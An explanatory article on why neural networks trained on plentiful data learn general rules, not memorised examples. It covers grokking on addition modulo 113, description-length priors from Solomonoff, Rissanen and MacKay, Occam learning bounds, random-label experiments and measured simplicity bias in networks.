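# Why neural networks trained on abundant data learn general rules instead of memorising examples

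## What it means for a network to learn a rule or to memorise

A neural network generalises when it correctly answers cases that were not in its training data. It memorises when it stores information about particular training examples that does not help with new ones. Large networks often have room to store their training examples one by one, yet many learn a rule, a compact procedure that also works on new cases. Why they do so is one of the older puzzles in deep learning theory. A common Bayesian answer is that training behaves as if it began with a preference for simple functions, and that once data are plentiful, a rule is a simpler description of them than a list of examples. The mathematics goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, but most experiments testing the idea on neural networks are less than ten years old.

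### Networks, parameters and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple steps arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds adjustable constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes the whole function as $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. In one of Freeborn's examples, the input is the 784 numbers that make up a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, and the output is the probability that the picture shows a cat. With other parameter values, the same network would compute a quite different function of those numbers.

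Training starts from random parameters and a set of examples, each pairing an input with its correct output, or label. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. One complete pass over the examples is an epoch. Many experimenters also add weight decay, which steadily shrinks all parameters towards zero. Apart from such additions, only the loss on the training examples guides the process.

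A low training loss therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned a rule or memorised its examples. To help distinguish the two, researchers set aside some examples as a test set, which they don't use to adjust the parameters, and measure the network's accuracy on it after training. High accuracy on the training set with poor accuracy on the test set is the usual sign of memorising.

### Adding two numbers modulo 113

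A small task makes the difference easy to see. The network is given two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. So 20 and 30 give 50, while 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, few enough to check every one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used this version in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They adapted it from experiments by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) in *Grokking*, which used a modulus of 97. The task is harder for a network than it looks to a person, because each number arrives as an arbitrary symbol and nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50. Power and colleagues compare it to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

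Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the pairs and tested it on all the others. An undated replication, 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, gives exact figures: 3,830 pairs for training, which leaves 8,939 for testing. By epoch 136 the network had more than 99% of the training pairs right, but on the held-out pairs it stayed near chance, which here means about one correct answer in 113. When the run ended, at epoch 40,000, it had every pair right in both sets. (Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.)

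The early and late networks are examples of the two kinds of solution. The early network presumably stores something like a list across its parameters, with an entry for each training pair and nothing for the other pairs. The late network uses a procedure, which Nanda and colleagues worked out from its parameters. It places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the two angles. Because a full turn leads back to the starting point, adding the angles gives the remainder without a further step. The network uses several such circles at once, which makes the right answer stand out more clearly from its neighbours. The two networks give practically the same answers on the 3,830 training pairs, so only their answers on the other 8,939 pairs can be used to tell them apart.

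Those 8,939 pairs were a random sample from the same table as the training pairs, which limits what success on them can prove. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), a transformer learned addition modulo 59 from a random 80% of the table and reached 100% accuracy. When it was trained instead on everything except one solid square in the middle of the table, about 92% of the pairs, it got parts of the square wrong. It had more examples than before, but none close to the missing cases. A network can therefore score perfectly on new cases from the training distribution (the source of its training examples) and still fail on new cases from a different one.

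### Bayes' rule and bits of description

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $D$:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}$$

$P(h)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing any data. $P(D \mid h)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. $P(h \mid D)$ is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. The denominator $P(D)$ is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posteriors add up to one, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

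Suppose an unknown operation is either addition or multiplication, with prior probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. The first example, that 2 and 2 give 4, has likelihood 1 under both hypotheses, so their probabilities stay at 3/4 and 1/4. The next example, that 2 and 3 give 5, is impossible under multiplication, so the posterior probability of addition rises to 1. Data rule out hypotheses that fit badly, but when hypotheses fit equally well, only the prior can favour one over another. In the modular addition experiment, the list and the circle procedure both fit all 3,830 training pairs. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* concludes that some property of the learning process, rather than a better fit, must have favoured the circle procedure.

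In the Bayesian account that property is a prior in favour of short descriptions, with length measured in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so $k$ bits can distinguish $2^k$ possibilities. Seven bits can distinguish 128, which is enough to pick out one of the 113 remainders. The description length of a function is the number of bits needed to specify it in some stated language. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes, at most $2^k$ predictors can have a description of $k$ bits or fewer. With so few candidates, none of them is likely to match thousands of examples by luck.

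Bits can also measure how well a function predicts. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) assigns each label a length in bits based on the probability that the function gave it. A correct label takes no bits if the function was certain of it, one bit if its probability was one half, and two bits if it was one quarter. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the function plus the number needed for all the labels given the function. A crude function has a short description, but the labels then make up much of the total length.

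### The explanation and its three claims

A memorised list needs an entry for every distinct training example, so its description grows with the dataset. In addition modulo 113, each answer adds just under seven bits. A rule has the same length whether the training set holds fifty pairs or five thousand, so the list is the shorter description only when the dataset is small enough. A learner whose prior favours short descriptions should therefore memorise at first and switch to the rule once the dataset passes a certain size. If gradient descent behaves like such a learner, a network with enough data will learn the rule even when it has ample room for the list.

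This argument combines three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

- Networks favour simple functions. Among the functions that fit the training data, training tends to arrive at one with a short description.
- Abundant data make memorising expensive. As distinct examples accumulate, storing them costs more than a rule does.
- The simple rule is the one that people wanted. The shortest procedure that fits the labels is also the one the labels were meant to teach.

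Gradient descent follows a single path through the space of parameters and computes no priors or posteriors, so whether networks favour simple functions has to be tested by experiment. The answer also depends on what counts as simple. Power and colleagues trained networks on the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Even with 95% of the table to learn from, the networks in effect memorised the examples and did not generalise within the training time allowed. This could be because the formula, though short in algebra, is complex for a transformer to represent, or because a simple solution existed but gradient descent did not reach it in time.

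A list on paper gets longer with each example, but a network's parameters are there whether or not training uses them, so memorising more examples is a disadvantage only if something in training penalises storage. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, tested this for modular addition under weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence as the number of examples increased, while networks that had learned the rule did not. Results varied considerably between runs, but the trend is the one the explanation requires, with parameter size standing in for bits.

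For modular addition, the intended rule is certain to be correct because the experimenters used it to make the labels. With most data, there is no such guarantee. Marty and colleagues discuss the task of sorting photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. Water birds mostly appear in front of water, so a network can do well by looking at the background. This simple rule also works on new photographs from the same collection, but it fails on a photograph of a duck in a field. A network could learn this rule even if it favoured simple functions and had far too many photographs to memorise.

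### More examples or more passes

"More data" can mean more distinct examples or more epochs over the same ones, and the two can have opposite effects. In the explanation above, only distinct examples lengthen the list, because a second pass over the data reuses the entry for 20 and 30. Repetition can also make memorising more useful. If a document occurs a hundred times in a training set, storing it once improves a hundred predictions. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), image generators trained on a collection with some duplicated pictures memorised the duplicates but still generalised from the rest.

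*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), which studies the same family of generators, shows most clearly that more data and longer training have opposite effects. The training time the models needed to generalise did not depend on the number of examples. They began to memorise later, after a time proportional to that number. A larger training set therefore delayed memorisation, and longer training on the same set led to it.

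A little repetition of training text does almost no harm to language models. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on the same text for between one and sixteen epochs. For predicting unseen text, a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text, and later passes were worth less and less. Of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended up worse than that single pass. Repeating only some of the documents can also do harm. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, gave 10% of training to a pool of repeated documents and varied how often each one recurred. A model of 344 million parameters did worst at roughly 155 repeats, where it performed only as well as one trained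 without repeats on 67% of the computation. A larger pool with few repeats generally did less harm, and so did a tiny pool with very many.

In other experiments, repetition helped. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers on three mathematical tasks, including multiplication modulo a number. For a fixed number of training steps, small sets of examples used many times gave better results than large sets used once. The modular addition network also needed repetition, making about 10,000 passes over the same 3,830 pairs before it could add pairs it had not seen. Power and colleagues used a table of combined permutations to measure how much more training a network needs when it has fewer examples. When the training set held around 25 to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to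 50%.

Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned modular addition and continued to train them on a small part of the addition table. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from perfect to almost zero. On tasks this small, it seems that the number of distinct examples largely determines whether training ends in the rule or in memorisation, while the number of passes determines whether training runs long enough to reach that solution. It is harder to tell whether a language model has learned a rule or memorised examples, because ordinary text mixes many rules with facts that a model can only memorise, and training usually stops long before the model settles on one solution.

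## 1964 to 1992: the preference for short descriptions becomes mathematics

The preference for simple explanations is far older than computers. William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century friar, wrote that one should not posit plurality without necessity. According to *William of Ockham (1285-1349)*, his teacher Duns Scotus used similar words, and Aristotle expressed much the same preference in the *Physics*. This maxim, known as Occam's razor, doesn't specify how to measure simplicity or how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation. Ray Solomonoff expressed the preference as a prior probability, Jorma Rissanen developed it into a method for choosing models, and Anselm Blumer and colleagues used it to prove a guarantee about new cases. David MacKay then showed that part of the preference follows from Bayes' rule even when the prior gives simple and complex models equal probability.

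### Solomonoff's prior over programs

Solomonoff wanted a general method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. Bayes' rule needs a prior for this, and Solomonoff (1964) derived one from the lengths of computer programs in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. He had outlined the idea in a 1960 report, which Gács and Vitányi (2011) quote at length in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. A description of a sequence is a binary program that outputs it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If the shortest description has $n$ digits, the sequence gets the prior probability $2^{-n}$. A million zeros have a very short program and so a high prior probability, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the sequence itself.

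The modern version, which rests on later work by Leonid Levin, counts every program that produces the sequence, long or short. Imagine feeding the machine an endless series of coin tosses as its input. The chance that the tosses begin with a particular program $p$ of $|p|$ bits is $2^{-|p|}$, so the chance that the machine's output begins with the sequence $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

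The sum includes only programs that need their last bit to complete $x$, so that no run of tosses counts twice. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has less than a thousandth of its weight. The predicted probability that $y$ comes after $x$ is $M(xy)/M(x)$.

The length of the shortest program that produces $x$ is now known as its Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, after Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached the idea independently in 1963 and 1964. For Solomonoff it was a by-product of his prior, $M(x)$, and $-\log_2 M(x)$ is never far from $K(x)$. Neither $M(x)$ nor $K(x)$ is computable. One can run all short programs and wait, but some never stop, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually print $x$. A file compressor can therefore put an upper limit on $K(x)$, but it can't show that no shorter program exists.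 Gács and Vitányi accordingly treat Solomonoff's formula as an ideal to guide practical prediction, not a method for carrying it out.

### Minimum description length

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, gave the idea a form that people could use. The number of digits needed to write down a series of measurements depends on the model one assumes for them, so Rissanen chose the model that makes the number smallest. This settles both how many parameters the model has and what their values are. In the simplest version, the message consists of a function $h$ followed by the data $D$ given $h$, and the best function is the one that minimises

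$$L(h) + L(D \mid h)$$

This is the same as maximising posterior probability. An efficient code gives an outcome of probability $P$ a codeword of about $-\log_2 P$ bits. The conversion also works the other way. If no codeword is the beginning of another, then assigning each codeword of length $L$ the probability $2^{-L}$ gives probabilities that add up to at most one. So $L(h)$ can stand for $-\log_2 P(h)$, and $L(D \mid h)$ for $-\log_2 P(D \mid h)$. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and changing the sign gives

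$$-\log_2 P(h \mid D) = L(h) + L(D \mid h) + \log_2 P(D)$$

The last term is the same for every function, so the function with the shortest total description is also the most probable given the data. A function whose total is one bit shorter than another's is twice as probable. Anyone who chooses a code for functions therefore implicitly chooses a prior over them.

### A list against a rule in addition modulo 113

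The modular addition task from the first section shows the trade-off. Assume that sender and receiver both know which pairs are in the training set, so the message only has to convey the answers. A list of answers then takes $\log_2 113$, or about 6.82, bits per example. Suppose that a program for the rule takes 5,000 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration. Once the receiver has the rule, it needs no more bits to work out the answers.

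| Training examples | Cost of the list (bits) | Cost of the rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 682 | 5,000 |
| 733 | about 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 3,830 (30% of the table) | about 26,100 | 5,000 |
| 12,769 (the whole table) | about 87,100 | 5,000 |

The two descriptions are equally long at 5,000 / 6.82, or about 733 examples. If each list entry also had to include its pair, it could need up to 13.6 more bits, and this crossover point could come as early as 244 examples.

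After $m$ examples, the odds in favour of the rule over the list are $2^{6.82m - 5000}$ to one. They are even at about 733 examples and exceed $10^{20}$ to one by 743. An ideal Bayesian learner would therefore go from near certainty in the list to near certainty in the rule within a few examples.

Listing the answers does not compress them. Writing the list into the description of the function takes 6.82 bits per answer, the same as sending the answers with no function at all. The list only moves those bits from the second part of the message to the first.

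### How much the language matters

The 5,000 bits depend on the programming language, and Solomonoff needed some assurance that the choice of language would not decide everything. The invariance theorem gives a partial one. Take two universal languages, $U$ and $V$, and write in $U$ an interpreter, a program that runs programs written in $V$. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, anyone can turn a program in $V$ into a program in $U$ by putting the interpreter in front of it. Hence

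$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

and the same argument with the languages exchanged gives a bound in the other direction. The constant depends on the two languages but is the same for every $x$. Kolmogorov described the effect of changing the method of description as "only … the addition of a bounded term". For probabilities, the theorem means that the prior based on $U$ gives every sequence at least $2^{-c}$ times the probability that the prior based on $V$ gives it.

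A fixed number of bits becomes negligible as a sequence grows without limit, but the addition table has only 12,769 entries. In a language with modular addition built in, the rule might take 20 bits, which would make it shorter than a list of just three examples. In a language where the rule took 30,000 bits, it would become shorter than the list only after about 4,400 examples, so the list would be shorter for the 3,830 pairs on which Nanda and colleagues trained their network. If the rule took 100,000 bits, the list would be shorter even for the complete table. All of these languages satisfy the invariance theorem, and one could invent another that gives any particular function a one-bit name.

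So we can't use the theorem to predict when a network will stop memorising. We would also need to know which functions are easy for the network to learn, given its architecture and training.

### A guarantee for functions that fit all the data

A short description of past data is of little use if it fails on new data. In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a way to study this problem. A learner sees examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and its error is the probability that it misjudges a new case from the same distribution. In this framework, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a learner succeeds if it has an efficient way to find a nearly minimal function that fits its examples. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) reproduces the central step of their argument in a few lines.

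Before seeing any data, fix a set of at most $2^K$ functions, which is enough for every function with a description of $K$ bits. Call a function bad if its error is greater than $\varepsilon$. A bad function gets one random example right with a probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and it gets $m$ independent examples right with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The set contains at most $2^K$ bad functions, so the probability that even one of them fits all the examples is at most

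$$2^K (1-\varepsilon)^m \le 2^K e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

This is no greater than a chosen small number $\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With that many examples, every function in the set that fits them all has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. If the description is 50 bits long, 393 examples are enough to keep the error to at most 10%, with a 1% risk of failure.

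For the illustrative 5,000-bit rule, the same formula gives about 34,700 examples, nearly three times as many as there are pairs in the table. The bound holds for every distribution and every set of $2^K$ functions, so it is loose. Rivest also gives a minimum. An example can't supply more information than its label contains, so identifying one of $2^K$ equally likely functions takes, on average, labels containing at least $K$ bits in total. At 6.82 bits per answer, that is 733 examples, the same as the crossover point.

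The formula never gives a guarantee for a list, because the list's $K$ increases by 6.82 bits with each example and the right-hand side therefore always exceeds $m$. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* allows the description to grow with the number of examples, but more slowly, in proportion to $m^\beta$ with $\beta$ below 1. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the number of examples needed goes to infinity.

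Finding the shortest function that fits the data is often computationally intractable, but the guarantee does not require it. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer et al., 1989) showed that a function considerably shorter than the data is enough. For example, it is intractable to find the smallest number of rectangles that cover all the positive points in a plane and none of the negative ones. However, a simple method that always adds the rectangle covering the most remaining positive points, while still excluding the negative ones, comes close enough to the minimum for learning.

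The same paper also replaced the count of functions with a finer measure of a class's capacity, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension. This is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, some functions separate inputs into two groups with a flat boundary. If each input consists of 100 yes-or-no values, naming one of these functions may take close to 10,000 bits, but the dimension of the class is at most 101. A count of bits can therefore greatly overstate how many examples a learner needs.

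The proof of the finite-class bound uses $K$ only to limit the number of functions in the set. The same bound holds for any set of $2^K$ functions that the learner fixes in advance, even if all of them are very long programs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) therefore argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that such theorems support using simple classes rather than preferring simple individual functions.

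### MacKay's Occam factor

In the methods of Solomonoff and Rissanen, the preference for simplicity comes in through the prior or the code. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, compared models that all start with the same prior probability and found that Bayes' rule still penalises the flexible ones. A model $H$ in this sense is a whole family of functions, such as all straight lines or all cubic curves, with parameters $w$ and a prior over their values. Bayes' rule ranks such families by how probable each one made the data before anyone fitted its parameters. MacKay calls this quantity the evidence:

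$$P(D \mid H) = \int P(D \mid w, H)\,P(w \mid H)\,dw$$

A model's marginal likelihood is an average over all the parameter values the model allows, so one excellent setting among many poor ones does not make it high.

Suppose the model has one parameter, with a prior spread evenly over a range of width $\Delta_0 w$. The density of the prior is then $1/\Delta_0 w$ everywhere in that range. Suppose also that only values in a narrow band of width $\Delta w$, around the best value $\hat w$, fit the data well. The integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width:

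$$P(D \mid H) \approx P(D \mid \hat w, H) \times \frac{\Delta w}{\Delta_0 w}$$

The first factor is the likelihood at the best fit, and the second is the Occam factor, the fraction of the prior range that still fits once the data are seen. If the range was 10 units wide and only a band of 0.1 fits, the Occam factor is 1/100, a penalty of 6.6 bits. For $k$ parameters and a bell-shaped posterior, MacKay's formula for the factor is $P(\hat w \mid H)\,(2\pi)^{k/2}(\det A)^{-1/2}$, where the matrix $A$ measures how sharply the posterior curves at its peak. A model that needs many precisely set parameters has a very small Occam factor.

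This penalty arises automatically because the probabilities that a model gives to all possible data sets must add up to one. A flexible model has to spread its probability over many data sets, while a rigid model concentrates it on a few, so if one of those few occurs, the rigid model will have given it a higher probability.

The evidence can be counted exactly for three models of the modular addition table, given equal prior probability. The first contains only addition modulo 113. The second contains all of the roughly 1.44 million functions of the form $ua + vb + w$ modulo 113, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ range from 0 to 112. The third contains every possible table. Each model includes a function that fits the training pairs perfectly, so the best-fit likelihood is 1 in all three cases, and the evidence is the fraction of the model's functions that fit. For the first model this fraction is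 1. In the second, three suitable examples eliminate all functions but one, which lowers the log evidence by 20.5 bits, and further examples leave it unchanged. In the third, every new example divides the fraction by 113, which lowers the log evidence by another 6.82 bits. After 3,830 examples the total reduction is 26,100 bits, the same number needed to list the answers.

One could avoid this penalty by looking at the data first and then proposing a single complete list as the model. MacKay discusses such a case, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the "Sure Thing" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis the data had to be exactly what they turned out to be, so its evidence is enormous. But an immense number of similar hypotheses have to share the prior probability, and each gets almost none. MacKay regards a prior against complex hypotheses as a second kind of Occam's razor, separate from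 the one in the evidence, and leaves it out of his calculations.

A model with many parameters need not have a small Occam factor. If the data leave a parameter undetermined, $\Delta w$ is about as large as $\Delta_0 w$, and the parameter costs almost nothing. MacKay fitted noisy points with a weighted sum of 60 bump-shaped functions, using a constant $\alpha$ to control how strongly the prior favoured smooth curves. With $\alpha$ at 6,000 the curve was too flat to follow the points, and with a very small $\alpha$ it followed the noise. The evidence was highest at 2.5. He also derived the number of parameters that the data effectively determine,

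$$\gamma = \sum_{a=1}^{k} \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a + \alpha}$$

where $\lambda_a$ measures how strongly the data fix one direction in parameter space. The result lies between zero and the full number of parameters, $k$. In a companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay applied the evidence to neural networks and found that it correlated well with performance on new cases when the model suited the problem. The bell-shaped approximation breaks down, however, when many parameter settings give the same function, as happens in large networks.

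Not all statisticians take the Occam factor as a reason to prefer small models. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), a blog exchange with MacKay, Andrew Gelman replied that he almost always wished he were fitting a bigger model than the one he was using. The crudeness of his models had usually held him back, since bigger models need bigger prior distributions. The two positions are compatible because, in MacKay's framework, a model includes its prior over the parameters. If a large model's prior already favours smooth functions, the Occam factor may reduce its evidence very little.

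### The prior fades as data accumulate

For two functions $h_1$ and $h_2$, the equation for the posterior gives

$$\log_2 \frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \big[L(h_2) - L(h_1)\big] + \big[L(D \mid h_2) - L(D \mid h_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference in simplicity, which does not depend on the data. The second is the difference in fit. If one function predicts better than the other, it grows in proportion to the number of examples and eventually outweighs the first.

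Suppose a table follows addition modulo 113 in 90% of cases and a more complicated pattern in the rest. A 5,000-bit rule captures only the addition, while a 6,000-bit rule is always right. If we give the shorter rule's answer a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 112 answers, describing the labels takes an average of 1.15 bits per example. The longer rule needs no extra bits for the labels, so after about 870 examples it has the shorter total description. Abundant data therefore favour accuracy, because the simpler rule's 1,000-bit advantage stays fixed while the bits it needs for the labels grow with the number of examples.

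Solomonoff later proved a general version of this result. If a computable probability distribution generates an infinite sequence, the expected squared errors of his predictions add up to a finite total, which is at most roughly the complexity of the distribution. A more complex distribution therefore allows more error, but the predictions still converge. Gács and Vitányi illustrate this with a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. The probability that Solomonoff's formula assigns to the correct next digit approaches one for the digits of π and one half for the random digits.

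The rule also predicts more accurately than the list. A list that covers 733 examples has only a 1 in 113 chance of giving the right answer for the next one. To keep fitting the data, the learner has to replace the list with a longer one after each example, while the same rule keeps predicting correctly.

When two functions agree on every example, the second bracket stays at zero, so more data never changes the odds set by the prior. If the background matched the bird in every photograph from the first section, more photographs like these would never count against the rule that looks only at the background. If 1% of the photographs broke the pattern, this ideal learner would eventually give up the background rule, even if the rule for recognising the birds themselves took thousands of bits more to describe.

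## 2017 to 2025: networks that can memorise anything turn out to favour simple functions

Blumer and colleagues' guarantee covers a learner that chooses from a limited set of functions. Statisticians concluded from results of this kind that a model flexible enough to fit anything would overfit, meaning that it would pick up accidents of the training data and then do badly on new cases. On this view, as a model becomes more flexible, its error on new cases first falls because it captures more of the real pattern, then rises because it starts to capture noise. Neural networks were already an awkward case in 1995, when the statistician Leo Breiman asked why networks with so many parameters did not overfit (recounted in Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*).

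### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made the puzzle much sharper. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several networks on the true labels, then the same networks again on random labels, which a network can only memorise. The table gives the accuracies of networks trained without any measures against overfitting. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

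| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

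Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones, and the networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and their test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels.

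A random choice among ten classes takes 3.32 bits, so the 50,000 random labels amount to about 166,000 bits. A set of functions that includes every possible labelling of those photographs therefore has a $K$ of at least 166,000 in the formula from the previous section. The formula would require about 230,000 examples to guarantee an error of at most 50%, and the networks had less than a quarter of that number.

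The random labels are also evidence against the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can express. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the same training procedure reached functions that fitted pure noise. The usual measures against overfitting did not account for the difference either. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the test set with weight decay and random cropping of the photographs, and still scored 85.75% without them.

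Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on images, some of which had random labels, and tested them throughout training on correctly labelled images. Test accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the random labels, then fell as they fitted more of them. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise the exceptions later.

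Double descent also departs from the classical picture. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues compared models of increasing size, including neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. Error on new cases fell and then rose, as classical theory predicts, until the models were just large enough to fit every training example. Beyond that size it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that other researchers had noticed such curves decades before, and that for several methods other than deep learning, counting parameters differently may restore the classical shape. Belkin's explanation is that a larger class of functions contains everything in a smaller one, so the smoothest function that fits all the data is at least as smooth in the larger class. A larger class helps only if training tends to pick a smooth function from the many that fit.

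### The probability of a function under random parameters

At the University of Oxford, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for such a preference in networks that had had no training at all. If one draws a network's parameters at random many times, some functions may come up more often than others. The probability of a function $f$ is

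$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the distribution from which the parameters come, and $\mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]$ is 1 if the parameters $\theta$ produce $f$ and 0 otherwise. $P(f)$ is therefore the share of parameter space, weighted by $p$, in which the network computes $f$. In the Bayesian account, this is the network's prior.

They measured it on a task small enough that any function can be written out in full. The input is seven yes-or-no values, which gives 128 possible inputs, and the output is a single yes or no. A function is a string of 128 bits, one for each input, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units and could express almost all of them. If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

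Some functions came up again and again. Their frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The fitted curve gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89 and, if extended to all the functions, implies that their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the parameters made little difference.

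The frequent functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts how often a new pattern appears as one goes through the 128 bits in order, much as a file compressor does. More probable functions were also simpler by other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. In a larger test, they used 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and a network with four convolutional layers, the type designed for images. More probable labellings again tended to be simpler, judged by how many photographs lay close to a boundary between the two labels.

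### An upper limit on complex functions

A general result about input-output maps, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis had published earlier in 2018, suggested what form the preference should take:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. With $a = 1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have, as in Solomonoff's prior.

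The argument uses the same link between probabilities and code lengths as minimum description length. If a short program computes $P(f)$ for every function, that program and a codeword of about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits together describe $f$ completely, so a function with a high probability must have a short description. The strict proof assumes a finite list of parameter settings and a simple map from parameters to functions.

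The bound rules out functions that are both probable and complex, but it allows simple functions to be arbitrarily rare. A network that could express only constant functions, or only linear ones, would satisfy it and still be unable to learn most rules. The bound therefore explains almost nothing about why networks generalise. Valle Pérez and colleagues themselves point out that it shows what form a bias would take but does not prove that a map is biased.

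The case for a simplicity bias therefore depends on the measurements. The seven-input network could express almost every function, yet random parameters gave simple ones far more often. This doesn't make every function with a short program probable. Copying a binary number from input to output is about as simple as a program can be, but a fully connected network trained only on odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones. All odd numbers end in 1, so the training data never includes a final 0, and the network has no simple way to express that each output digit should equal the input digit in the same position. Recognising palindromes causes similar trouble. The prior seems to favour functions that are simple for the network's architecture, which only partly overlap with those that have short programs.

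### Weakening the preference on purpose

A network that favours simple functions may generalise well for some other reason. Testing this requires changing the preference and seeing whether generalisation changes too, which is difficult in most networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to do it in networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function, between layers. A deep tanh network becomes chaotic when its initial weights have a large spread. Small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and similar inputs often end up with unrelated outputs. Raising the standard deviation of the weights, $\sigma_w$, from 1 to 8 considerably weakened the preference for simple functions. At $\sigma_w = 1$ the prior closely resembled that of an ordinary network.

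The task was again to learn a function of seven yes-or-no values, with networks ten layers deep and 40 units wide. The researchers chose target functions of different complexity. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it got them all right, then tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. The training data don't determine the outputs for the other 64 inputs, so $2^{64}$ functions, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, fit the data perfectly, and only one of these is the target.

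On simple targets, the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ made far fewer errors than those with $\sigma_w = 8$. The function they found most often was usually simpler than the target, whereas the chaotic networks usually found a more complex one. The gap in errors narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex ones. For comparison, functions picked at random from all those that fitted the 64 examples did no better than guessing on the rest.

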